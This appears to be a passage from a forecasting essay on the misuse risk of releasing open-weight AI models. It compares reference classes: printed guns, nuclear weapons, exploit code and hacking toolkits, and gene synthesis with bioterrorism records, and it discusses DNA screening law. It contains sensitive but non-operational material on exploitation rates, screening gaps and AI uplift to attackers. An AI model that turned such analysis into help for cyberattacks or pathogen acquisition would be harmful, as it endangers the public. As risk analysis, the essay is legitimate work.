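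The evidence on substitutes is also mixed. Britain, where legal guns are hard to get, had nine of the 35 extremist cases, more than any other country. This is consistent with people printing guns when they lack alternatives. But British prosecutors can bring terrorism charges over the files alone, which adds cases that other countries might not count.

The recording of homemade guns has also changed. *Privately Made Firearms*, a report by ATF, the US agency that traces guns, shows recoveries of these guns rising from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023. The agency attributes part of the increase to police learning to recognise them. Most of the guns recovered early on were made from kits, and the agency did not improve its system for recording printed guns until August 2024.

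Gun files are therefore a fair analogue for the delay between an irrevocable release and misuse when users also need equipment. The delay should be shorter for cyberattacks, which need less equipment. The files are no guide to attacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage or epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, because one printed gun can harm only a few people at a time.

### Nuclear weapons

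Knowing how to attack with nuclear weapons does little to help anyone defend against them, and the same is true of deliberately caused epidemics. Shevlane and Dafoe consider what would have happened if scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but the research would not have helped either country build better bunkers.

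Most of the other features differ. Governments kept the crucial knowledge secret, so the record shows the results of withholding it. Building a bomb also takes scarce material and large industrial plants, and a state that uses one can expect retaliation. Those two obstacles may explain much of the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945. Neither stops an anonymous person from downloading a model, although someone planning a biological attack would still face a different material bottleneck. For Question B, nuclear weapons illustrate how much a bottleneck can prevent, but they do not supply a base rate for open release.

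### Choosing the class that gives the desired answer

Cheng imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and sues. She has to show that the spill doubled her risk, so she wants her background risk to look low. She compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes. Both arguments are reasonable, so a jury's sense of what is reasonable does not help much in choosing between them.

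The choice of comparison also favors one side in arguments about AI. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that concepts borrowed from computer security were especially well suited to arguing for prompt and full disclosure. An opponent of release can cite nuclear weapons to argue against it. Forecasters sometimes call this exchange "reference class tennis". *Taboo "Outside View"* argues that people now apply the term "outside view" to too many different kinds of reasoning, and recommends replacing it with more precise words. A loose comparison with one past technology should not be given the weight of a base rate just because its author calls it the outside view.

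When someone picks a reference class to get the answer they want, it often shows in which cases they leave out. The class "published software, apart from hacking tools" excludes the cases most likely to give a high estimate of harm, while comparing AI only with pathogens and bombs excludes those most likely to give a low one. It is also suspicious if a feature counts against one analogue but not against another that shares it, or if every case in the class had the same outcome.

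The best way to avoid biased selection is to set the criteria before looking at outcomes. The forecaster writes down which features matter, whether each one raises or lowers the estimate, and how many cases a class needs, then applies the same test to every analogue, including those that opponents propose. Listing the rejected analogues, with reasons, lets others check whether the test was applied consistently. Calculating estimates from the rejected classes as well shows whether excluding them favoured one answer.

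This works less well for famous technologies, because everyone already knows roughly how they turned out. Criteria that someone else published earlier offer some protection against hindsight. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote theirs in 2020, so they could not have chosen them to fit what later open-weight models did, though they knew the history of software flaws and nuclear weapons. Forecasters who prefer different classes can also state what each class implies for releases in the coming year and compare the predictions with what happens. This is feasible for the documented attacks in Question A, but they might wait decades for a result on the epidemics in Question B.

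## The record of exploit code and hacking tools

Exploit code is a natural first reference class for Question A. It spreads as easily as model weights, nobody can recall it once it is published, and using it requires no physical equipment beyond a computer. Researchers have published it for decades, partly to convince software makers that a flaw is real. The public record is also unusually good, because security organisations number each disclosed software flaw in a shared list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Analysts can therefore count the flaws, see which ones had public exploit code and check which ones attackers went on to use.

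### How often attackers exploit a flaw with public code

*Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, published in 2021 by the research firm Cyentia Institute, covers 59,695 flaws listed from 2017 to 2020. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. The exploitation rates a forecaster needs are therefore 1.3 ÷ 6.5 = 20% for flaws with public code and (3.7 − 1.3) ÷ (100 − 6.5) = 2.6% for flaws without it.

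Kenna Security commissioned the study and supplied most of the data. Kenna sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it benefits from the finding that few flaws matter and that public exploit code helps identify those that do. This is a reason to look for the same pattern in data from other sources.

The first report in the series, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, covers about 94,000 flaws from 1999 to 2017. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, followed 25,159 flaws from June 2016 to June 2018 for a year each. The same division gives these results:

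| Flaws published | Had public code | Exploited | Exploited, if code was public | Exploited, if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2017 | 22.4% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 6.9 |
| 2016–2018 | 8.8% | 3.7% | 16.5% | 2.4% | 6.8 |
| 2017–2020 | 6.5% | 3.7% | 20% | 2.6% | 7.8 |

A forecaster using the oldest data would expect attackers to exploit about one in nineteen flaws with public exploit code, while one using the newest data would expect one in five. The Cyentia Institute attributes the change mostly to record-keeping. The older data go back two decades and include flaws that attackers exploited long before the study. From 2017, many more organisations could add flaws to the list, which grew much faster than the supply of exploit code. The later study also used more sources of attack data.

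The ratio hardly moved. A likely reason is that better detection raises the recorded rate for both kinds of flaw by a similar factor, which cancels when one rate is divided by the other. But the three rows confirm each other less strongly than they appear to, because Jacobs worked at Cyentia, Kenna contributed data to all three studies, and the periods overlap.

More recent rates are lower. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports that by late October 2026, about 4.5% of some 103,000 flaws from January 2024 to March 2026 had public exploit code, and attackers had exploited about 1.6%. He counted a flaw as exploited only if it appeared in one of two catalogues of known attacks, whereas Cyentia also used detections from network sensors. The catalogues match Question A more closely because it requires public evidence of an attack. A forecaster who uses the 20% figure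 without adjusting it will probably set the probability too high for any single flaw.

"Public code" is just as hard to define. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) checked 75,807 flaws against two common collections of exploits and found that 4.1% had public code within a year. Where code appeared, the median wait was two days. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched 13 databases and found a published demonstration for 21.1% of 234,982 flaws.

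Much of what people publish does not work without further effort. Dang and colleagues asked eight people to reproduce 150 flaws from the published reports, and they could do so directly for only 28%, because the reports left out details or the testers could not rebuild the right software environment. Combining several reports and using a language model to fill gaps and diagnose errors raised the success rate to 78.7%. The low historical rates of exploitation therefore come from a period when attackers needed skill to use published code, and a model that supplies some of that skill makes the old code more dangerous too.

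### How much of the difference publication causes

The sevenfold ratio overstates the effect of publishing code, because people write exploits for the flaws most worth attacking. A flaw in widely used software that lets a stranger take control of a computer remotely attracts both researchers and criminals. Criminals would attack it more often than an obscure flaw even if no researcher had published an exploit for it.

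Jacobs and colleagues' data allow a partial correction. Attackers exploited 21.2% of the flaws in Microsoft products and 0.8% of those in Google's, so the vendor matters a great deal. Before any adjustment, the odds of exploitation (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) were about eight times as high for flaws with published code as for flaws without it. In a statistical model that also includes the vendor, the type of flaw and the number of references to it, they were about 4.5 times as high. Part of the drop occurs because the model counts code in ready-made attack toolkits separately. The model does not measure how many valuable machines run the software, which attackers surely care about.

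Publishing exploit code also makes attacks easier to detect, which complicates measurement. Sensors recognise an attack by comparing it with a signature, and the Cyentia Institute notes in a report that signatures are easier to write with published exploit code as a template. The same report found that recorded attacks rise fivefold when code comes out, but some of that rise may be attacks that were already happening and that sensors had missed.

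Attackers also often exploit flaws for which no exploit code has been published. In the data for 2017 to 2020, these were about two-thirds of all exploited flaws. Attackers wrote their own exploits, bought them or used flaws simple enough to need no program. Withholding code from publication would not have stopped those attacks, which matters when estimating marginal risk.

Evidence on timing comes closer to isolating a cause. In the 2017–2020 data, exploitation happened an average of 98 days earlier when the exploit code came out before the patch than when it came out afterwards. An earlier volume put the difference at 47 days. The gap widens the longer analysts watch, so neither number is fixed. The Cyentia Institute also found that defenders were slower when the code came first. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw, compared with 53 days when the patch came first, and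 detection signatures arrived later too. These findings contradict the argument, made by people who favour early publication, that it makes defenders fix flaws and detect attacks sooner.

The report concludes that it ruled out every other explanation, but it ruled out only the two it had listed. Flaws whose exploit code comes out before the patch may differ from other flaws to begin with. For instance, the makers of the affected software may be slow to answer researchers, and slow makers would leave attackers more time in any case. Still, the order of events plausibly matters for AI. A developer that gives defenders several months with a model before publishing the weights is more like a researcher who waits for the patch before publishing exploit code.

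Public exploit code may matter more for how widely attackers exploit a flaw than for whether anyone exploits it. Among exploited flaws, those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, and six times as many organisations detected attacks on them. For flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, the difference was nearly thirtyfold. These figures have the same confounder as the others.

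*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used records from 11 million computers to study what happens when a secret software flaw becomes public. It identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. The largest factors start from very small numbers, since most of the secret attacks had hit only a few machines. Disclosure also differs from releasing code, because attackers learn that a flaw exists and a patch often arrives at about the same time. The study is useful mainly as evidence that a capability can do modest harm for months while few people have it and far more once many people know about it.

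### From single exploits to toolkits

A toolkit resembles a general-purpose model more than a single exploit does. Metasploit, a free program for testing the security of computer systems, collects exploits that users can run with much less effort than writing their own. Rapid7's *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012) reports that Metasploit had 11 exploits at its release in October 2003, 18 six months later and 1,000 by December 2012. A forecast based on its first year would have missed most of what it could later do.

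Jacobs and colleagues found 283 flaws for which Metasploit or one of two similar toolkits included an exploit. Attackers exploited about 105 of these flaws (37.1%) within a year. They did not necessarily use the toolkits, but with more than a hundred such flaws in two years, it would be surprising if none of them had. If the reference class is popular hacking tools rather than single exploits, the answer to the first half of Question A, whether attackers will use the model at all, is close to yes.

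The toolkit class is less useful for estimating how much harm attacks cause. These studies record whether attackers exploited a flaw, so an attack that did no damage counts the same as one that shut down a shipping port.

### The most expensive cases

Losses from cyberattacks are heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large events make up most of the total. The best-known examples involve EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had developed and kept secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting their files and demanding payment. Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. In June, NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, spread from Ukraine to multinational companies.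 The White House estimated its cost at about $10 billion.

Both totals are rough, and EternalBlue accounts for only part of the second, because NotPetya also used stolen passwords to reach some machines that EternalBlue alone could not have infected. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. Attackers with state backing might have found another exploit, though probably not one as good at the time.

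Microsoft had issued a patch in March, a month before the leak and two months before WannaCry. By the standard of the timing data, this order was favourable, but WannaCry still did damage because so many organisations had not installed the patch.

Mirai was a program for taking over poorly secured cameras and routers and using them to flood websites with traffic. Its creators posted the source code on a hacking forum in September 2016, and other people built their own versions. The following month, an attack using Mirai on Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites unreachable for hours. The harm was mostly interrupted service, and it was far smaller than NotPetya's. Mirai is still a better model of the effects of an open release than the size of that harm would suggest, because the code gave many people a capability that a few had held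 before.

EternalBlue was stolen and leaked, and criminals published Mirai, so neither release was a researcher's decision. A forecaster asking how often a considered decision to publish ends badly should therefore leave both out of the class. They do belong in it if the question is what happens after a powerful capability becomes available to everyone, since a stolen file is as hard to recall as a published one. An intelligence agency's best exploit is also much more powerful than the average published one. The flaw behind EternalBlue was one of roughly 3,900 from 2017 to 2020 that had public code, but excluding it removes both of the attacks here that could have met the $1 billion threshold.

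### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The record of past exploits is a better basis for forecasts than alarm. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, issued urgent fixes for two critical flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) counts them among a wave of flaws that AI discovered. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first exploitation attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began soon after the patches came out.

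Many in the security industry expected widespread break-ins. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that, by 26 October, no one had been able to confirm any. Decoy servers had received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. One researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoys he had set up to be easy to exploit. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws.

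The gap between 50,000 attempts and 35 successes is a reason to be cautious about the exploitation rates above, some of which come from sensors that detect attempts rather than successes. The security analyst Sanabria judged that none of the public PHP2Shell exploits worked, so the case is not evidence that working attack code can become public and do little harm. Two security firms apparently had working exploits and kept them private. The head of one, Trail of Bits, described its exploit as "production-grade", according to SC Media UK. The firms' decision not to publish may partly explain why those ten days were calm.

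On 4 November, the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described the exploit as ravaging servers, but in December Irei was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported in late November that a further flaw had reopened the same route, a month after the fixes. A forecaster should therefore record the case as "no mass exploitation reported by 26 October" and keep checking.

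### When only defenders have the model

Until recently, people wrote exploit code, so the record above shows what people could find and build. Mosk provides early evidence on what changes when an AI model searches for flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at finding and exploiting software flaws than anything publicly available. Anthropic named twelve launch partners, most of them large American technology companies, and IBM joined in May. More than 40 unnamed organisations also had access from the launch, and about 150 more gained it in June. Anthropic's terms barred Chinese firms from all its models, so Mosk could compare the 13 named participants with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and after the launch.

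The participants' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month from a base of 29. Disclosures of serious flaws rose even more. The companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds from 1.4%.

The share can fall without any attacks being prevented. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. Mosk found roughly this pattern. Of the flaws participants disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. He calls the decline suggestive rather than established, since his sample contains only 13 firms with access, and his counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks. He found no sign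 of attackers exploiting the additional flaws. The benefit he looked for, fewer attacks on flaws that nobody had yet disclosed, had not appeared by September, though it could take longer than six months to show.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Chinese firms are smaller, disclose under different rules and have their own AI tools. In a comparison with 26 large firms outside China, the share exploited within one month did not fall significantly, but the share exploited within three months fell by about two-thirds.

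Glasswing gave selected defenders a model that was withheld from the public, including attackers, which limits what it shows about open weights. It does not show how many of those flaws attackers would have found first with the same model. It does suggest why attackers exploit so few flaws. Public exploit code for the participants' products grew about as fast as their disclosures, by around two-thirds relative to the large firms outside China, yet the number of flaws exploited stayed flat. Mosk notes that this would be expected if attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding targets. An open-weight model that does part of an attacker's work would increase that capacity, and forecasts based on historical rates would then be too low.

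### One patch, many flaws

The main difference between exploit code and open-weight models is how fully defenders can counter them. A patch stops one exploit, but an attacker with a model can look for another flaw. Forecasts based on the record of exploit code therefore underestimate how long a released model stays useful to attackers.

Defenders can use the same model to find flaws, and the Glasswing firms have found many this way. But a machine isn't protected until the fix is installed, and how long that takes varies widely between products. In the 2017–2020 data, organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP, a maker of business software. Fixes for Google and Microsoft products stayed ahead of attacks throughout the two years that the Cyentia Institute tracked. Fixes for Siemens, which makes industrial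 equipment, and the website software WordPress stayed ahead for only three of those 24 months.

Giving everyone an equally capable model could therefore favour defenders of a web browser but attackers of a factory controller. Even the best-resourced companies may find flaws faster than they can fix them. Mosk cites Anthropic's report that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed.

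This unevenness affects the two halves of Question A differently. The first half requires only one documented attack, and attackers can target the worst-maintained software, so faster patching elsewhere lowers the estimate very little. An attack that costs more than $1 billion usually has to reach many organisations at once, through software used almost everywhere, whose makers tend to have automatic updates and early access to strong models. That is a reason to lower the estimate for the second half, but only modestly, since Windows already had a patch when WannaCry struck.

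## The record of gene synthesis and published pathogen research

The record of exploit code is little use for Question B, because anyone who wants to start an epidemic needs an actual pathogen. Gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, is the past technology that comes closest to turning published information into a pathogen. A customer sends a company a genetic sequence as a string of letters and receives DNA with that sequence by post. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines and make the DNA themselves. Scientists use synthetic DNA to study diseases, develop medicines and improve crops.

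Governments have traditionally restricted access to dangerous pathogens by controlling the samples. Gene synthesis threatened to weaken that control. The genomes of many viruses are in public databases, and a published genome is as hard to recall as released model weights.

### Disputes over published viruses

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook in New York made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without a natural sample. The result changed the policy debate, though it did not surprise virologists, who had known since 1981 that DNA copied from the virus could produce it. Eckard Wimmer, one of the scientists, told the *New York Times* that the study was a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

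In 2005, researchers published a reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, after a federal advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the work and supported publication. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count the reconstruction among the episodes that confirmed people could get around existing safeguards. Another came in 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

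The third dispute followed in January 2018, when the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues published their synthesis of horsepox. Scientists had considered this infeasible because the virus has such a large genome. Horsepox is not a regulated virus, but it is related to smallpox. Both the US government and the synthesis companies began considering how to tighten their checks.

These publications added different amounts of risk. Poliovirus still circulated in 2002, so an attacker had other ways to get it. The 1918 influenza and smallpox were no longer circulating when the later papers appeared, so synthesis mattered more as a way to get them. Sceptics replied that a sequence and some DNA are not enough. They thought novices would still fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn at the bench and cannot fully write down.

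Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used synthesised DNA. Epstein and colleagues' history covers more than two decades and mentions none. They write that companies still fear a disaster traced to synthetic DNA, partly because it could hurt their future sales.

### How many biological attacks there have been

Biological attacks of any kind are rare. The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019, of which 38 involved biological weapons. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites a slightly different count of 33 for the same years.

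Counts of past bioterrorism incidents depend heavily on what they include. Tucker (1999), in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*, found 55 terrorist and 66 criminal events involving biological agents from 1960 to 1999, but many were hoaxes. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses figures of 42 terrorist incidents and 24 crimes from a 2015 risk assessment. The most recent of these counts comes from a database run by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, and described by Binder (2025) in *Foundational Datasets*. It covers 593 events from 1990 to 2024 in which non-state groups or individuals, mostly with ideological motives, used or sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 132 involved a biological agent, but only 28 of those were attacks or attempted attacks.

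| Source | What it counts | Period | Cases | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database | Terrorist events | 1970–2019 | 38 | 0.8 |
| Tucker | Terrorist and criminal events, with hoaxes | 1960–1999 | 121 | 3.0 |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Terrorist incidents | 1972–2014 | 42 | 1.0 |
| Binder | All events, including plots | 1990–2024 | 132 | 3.8 |
| Binder | Attacks and attempts | 1990–2024 | 28 | 0.8 |

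A forecaster could defend any rate from 0.8 to 3.8 a year without disagreeing with anyone about what happened.

Few of these events hurt anybody. In Tucker's data, eight criminal attacks killed 29 people and injured 31, and only one terrorist attack caused casualties. In that attack, in 1984, followers of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon to try to keep residents from voting in a local election. All 751 people who got food poisoning survived. The best-known later case is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. Binder reports 546 deaths and at least 5,845 injuries since 1990, but these totals cover all four kinds of weapon, and five in six of the attacks or attempts used chemicals. Known deaths from biological attacks in these sources therefore number in the dozens, while Question B is about an epidemic that kills more than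 100,000 people.

Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in START's database has used a toxin, a poison made by a living thing. Toxins do not spread from person to person, so none of them could have started an epidemic.

### Failed plots and missing cases

In Binder's data, only about 21% of the biological events reached an attack or attempt, compared with about 52% of the chemical ones. The comparison is rough, because 51 plots explored both kinds of agent and count twice, but it is consistent with biological weapons being harder to make. Binder also finds that the people involved generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 plots across all types of agent, and 12 of these led to a later plot with conventional weapons.

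Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 12 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the usual example of failure with biological weapons. It had considerable money and scientific expertise, but Tucker reports that it failed in ten attempts to attack cities with biological agents. One group's failures don't establish how hard the task is for everyone, but they are better evidence of its difficulty than an absence of attempts, because this group clearly wanted to succeed.

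All these counts miss cases. Tucker could include only events that had reached the police or the press. Binder also relies on public sources, and attributes the large share of American perpetrators mainly to the openness of US courts. China reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two others in the database's 35 years. This pattern more likely reflects what the authorities chose to publish than what happened. The definitions exclude other cases. The main database omits four of the five toxin attacks aimed at US presidents since 2012 because the motives were purely criminal.

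Under-reporting therefore makes the rate of small attacks look too low. The Oregon attack made hundreds of people ill, but the plot was discovered only when the cult collapsed and members turned informant. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be noticed, though investigators could still mistake its cause.

### What a record without disasters can prove

Small attacks are a poor basis for estimating the chance of an enormous one, so a forecaster can also count epidemics on the scale of Question B directly. Suppose first that people caused none in the 56 years from 1970 to 2025. That does not mean that the risk is zero. If the annual probability is *p* and each year is independent, the chance of *n* years without such an epidemic is

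(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the annual probability *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no such epidemic in 56 years. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* for *n* years without an epidemic, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Here it gives 3/56, or about 5.4% a year, so the record is compatible with a risk of roughly one such epidemic every 19 years. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 years without one.

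The record for attacks with synthesised DNA is even shorter. The 23 full years since the poliovirus paper give an upper bound of about 13% on the yearly chance of an attack of any size, and that assumes nobody has missed or concealed one.

An upper bound is not a best estimate. The simplest estimate, zero events divided by 56 years, would treat the epidemic as impossible. A common remedy, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, starts from a deliberately vague prior belief about the rate and updates it on the record. For *k* events in *n* years, the result is

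(*k* + ½) / *n*.

With no events, this gives a rate of about 0.9% a year. Adding half an event is a convention. A forecaster who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would add a whole event instead and get 1.8%, so the choice of prior alone can double the estimate when the record is empty.

Both calculations also assume that the risk stayed the same throughout, but in 1970 nobody could order a virus's genome from a company. Dropping the early decades would make the remaining years more similar to the present, but having fewer years would loosen the bound. The trend in attempts doesn't suggest that cheaper DNA has made attacks more common. Binder finds that ideologically motivated events of all four kinds have generally declined since about 2000, with no more than ten in any year since 2017.

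### The 1977 influenza and COVID-19

The assumption that people caused no large epidemic after 1970 is disputed. In 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus spread from China and the Soviet Union, twenty years after viruses of that subtype had stopped circulating in people. Published estimates put the death toll above 100,000. Geneticists found that the virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so it should have changed far more if it had been passing from host to host since then, and the simplest explanation is that it had been kept in a freezer.

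The virologist Peter Palese later reported hearing from a Chinese colleague that the 1977 influenza outbreak came from vaccine trials in which researchers exposed military recruits to live virus. His account is second-hand, and no records of such a trial have become public. Chinese scientists wrote in 1978 that the laboratories concerned had either never kept the virus or not worked with it for a long time, though they relied on the laboratories' own reports. Some researchers have suggested that the virus survived frozen in nature, but nobody has shown an influenza virus returning to people that way. Counting the outbreak as human-caused is reasonable, although nobody has settled whether a trial or a laboratory accident caused it.

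The origin of COVID-19 is much less clear. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, and investigators found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same samples. The related SARS virus had also reached people through the animal trade. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and Wuhan has a leading laboratory for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2025, the World Health Organization's expert group judged that the available evidence favoured an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied information the group had requested. US intelligence agencies have reached opposing conclusions, mostly with low confidence.

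The table shows what each classification does to the annual rate.

| Epidemics counted as human-caused | Jeffreys estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 1977 influenza | 2.7% | 8.5% |
| 1977 influenza and COVID-19 | 4.5% | 11.2% |

The estimate rises fivefold from the first row to the last, although the epidemics are the same in every row. Instead of choosing a row, a forecaster can weight each epidemic by the probability that people caused it. With invented probabilities of 80% for the 1977 epidemic and 30% for COVID-19, the count is 1.1 events and the estimate is (1.1 + 0.5)/56, or about 2.9%.

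If people did cause these epidemics, they probably did so by accident, during research or vaccine testing. This affects the second half of Question B, which is about how much open release adds to the risk. Professional laboratories already have skilled staff and materials, so an open-weight model would add relatively little to what they can do. It might help would-be attackers most, but no row includes a qualifying epidemic known to have come from an attack. Multiplying the 4.5% by a model's uplift to attackers would therefore mostly scale up the risk of accidents.

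### A supplier who can refuse

The most important difference between gene synthesis and open-weight models is probably that DNA usually comes from a company, which can compare the order with known dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and refuse to deliver. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, no company can screen their requests or refuse them.

For Question B, though, the difference is smaller than it looks. A person who gets advice from an open-weight model still has to obtain a pathogen, and if they try to do so through synthesis, they have to deal with the same companies as before. Part of the protection behind the quiet record therefore remains after the weights are released.

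It is hard to say how much screening has contributed to the lack of known misuse. Companies began to screen orders voluntarily in the early 2000s, two industry groups agreed written standards in 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report that found compliance widespread. They also describe a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies supplied DNA that researchers could have used to rebuild the 1918 influenza virus. An industry consortium called the test misleading, because the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at MIT. If the gaps in screening were real, though, screening was probably not the main obstacle, since nobody is known to have exploited them. A lack of skill or interest would explain the record better, and a capable model could make up for a lack of skill.

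Screening companies can improve their defences after a failure, but developers of open-weight models can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several DNA companies reported that some screening tools had missed harmful proteins redesigned with AI. They also helped produce a software update, after which the tools flagged 97% of the malicious orders.

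### Screening law at the end of 2026

No US law yet requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders. In 2024, the Biden administration issued rules that would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened. President Trump withdrew the rules in May 2025 and ordered a replacement within 90 days. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a new policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters with software that a federal standards agency has verified. The 2024 rules had relied on suppliers' own word. Suppliers must also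 check who is buying, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not bind private buyers or companies that sell only to them. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. A supplier that sells both to private buyers and to those the policy covers may well screen everyone, but it is not required to. A later administration could also rewrite the policy.

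Two bills would close the gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, regardless of who funds the purchase. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), a release from Cotton's office, lists the DNA companies Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among its supporters. Both companies have a reason to support a requirement, because they already pay for screening and compete with firms that do not. The House counterpart, H.R. 10197, followed in August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither bill has become law, and in mid-November NTI was urging Congress to merge them and pass the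 result early in its next term. A narrower bill on technical standards for screening, H.R. 3029, moved to the Senate in July, according to the tracking site BillTrack50.

Other countries are at a similar stage. Mehta and Hopkins report that Britain has voluntary guidance, while the European Union is considering mandatory screening with fines of up to 5% of global revenue and expects to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national policy, although its largest suppliers have joined the industry consortium. American buyers account for 30–40% of the world market, so a US law covering all sales would also affect foreign companies that want to sell to them.

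Screening will therefore probably become stricter within the twelve months after December 2026, but only for part of the market. Lowering the estimate for Question B as though S. 3741 had already passed would be a mistake.

### Whether biology favours attackers

Amodei's statement of July 2026, which Anthropic published during the dispute over open weights, gives a reason to think the quiet record may not last. The open letter from technology companies had argued that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with pandemic potential, using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. Someone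 has to design, test and manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to millions of people, and AI can speed up only some of that work.

He presents this as a worry, not a finding. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, and says the results should settle whether open models are riskier. He says the testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells access to closed models, but that doesn't affect whether the point about the speed of vaccines is correct.

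The usual reply is that attackers also face slow steps. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model that explains a procedure does not carry it out. Aum Shinrikyo's failures support this reply, as does the large share of biological plots that never reached an attempt. The argument about tacit knowledge also supports it, but sceptics first made that argument before language models could guide a novice through a problem. Epstein and colleagues, who set out the sceptical view, still think such models could substantially lower the expertise barrier.

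The disagreement is mainly about whether knowledge or hands-on ability is the greater obstacle to making biological weapons. If it is knowledge, an open-weight model would most help the people in Binder's database who wanted such weapons but lacked the skill, and their past failures are weak evidence of what they could do next. If it is hands-on ability, the historical rate should be a more reliable guide. Laboratory trials with novices can test which is true. Amodei's scenario also assumes that materials are widely available, which for synthetic DNA depends partly on whether Congress extends screening to private buyers.

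## The record of cryptography, scientific software and open-source code

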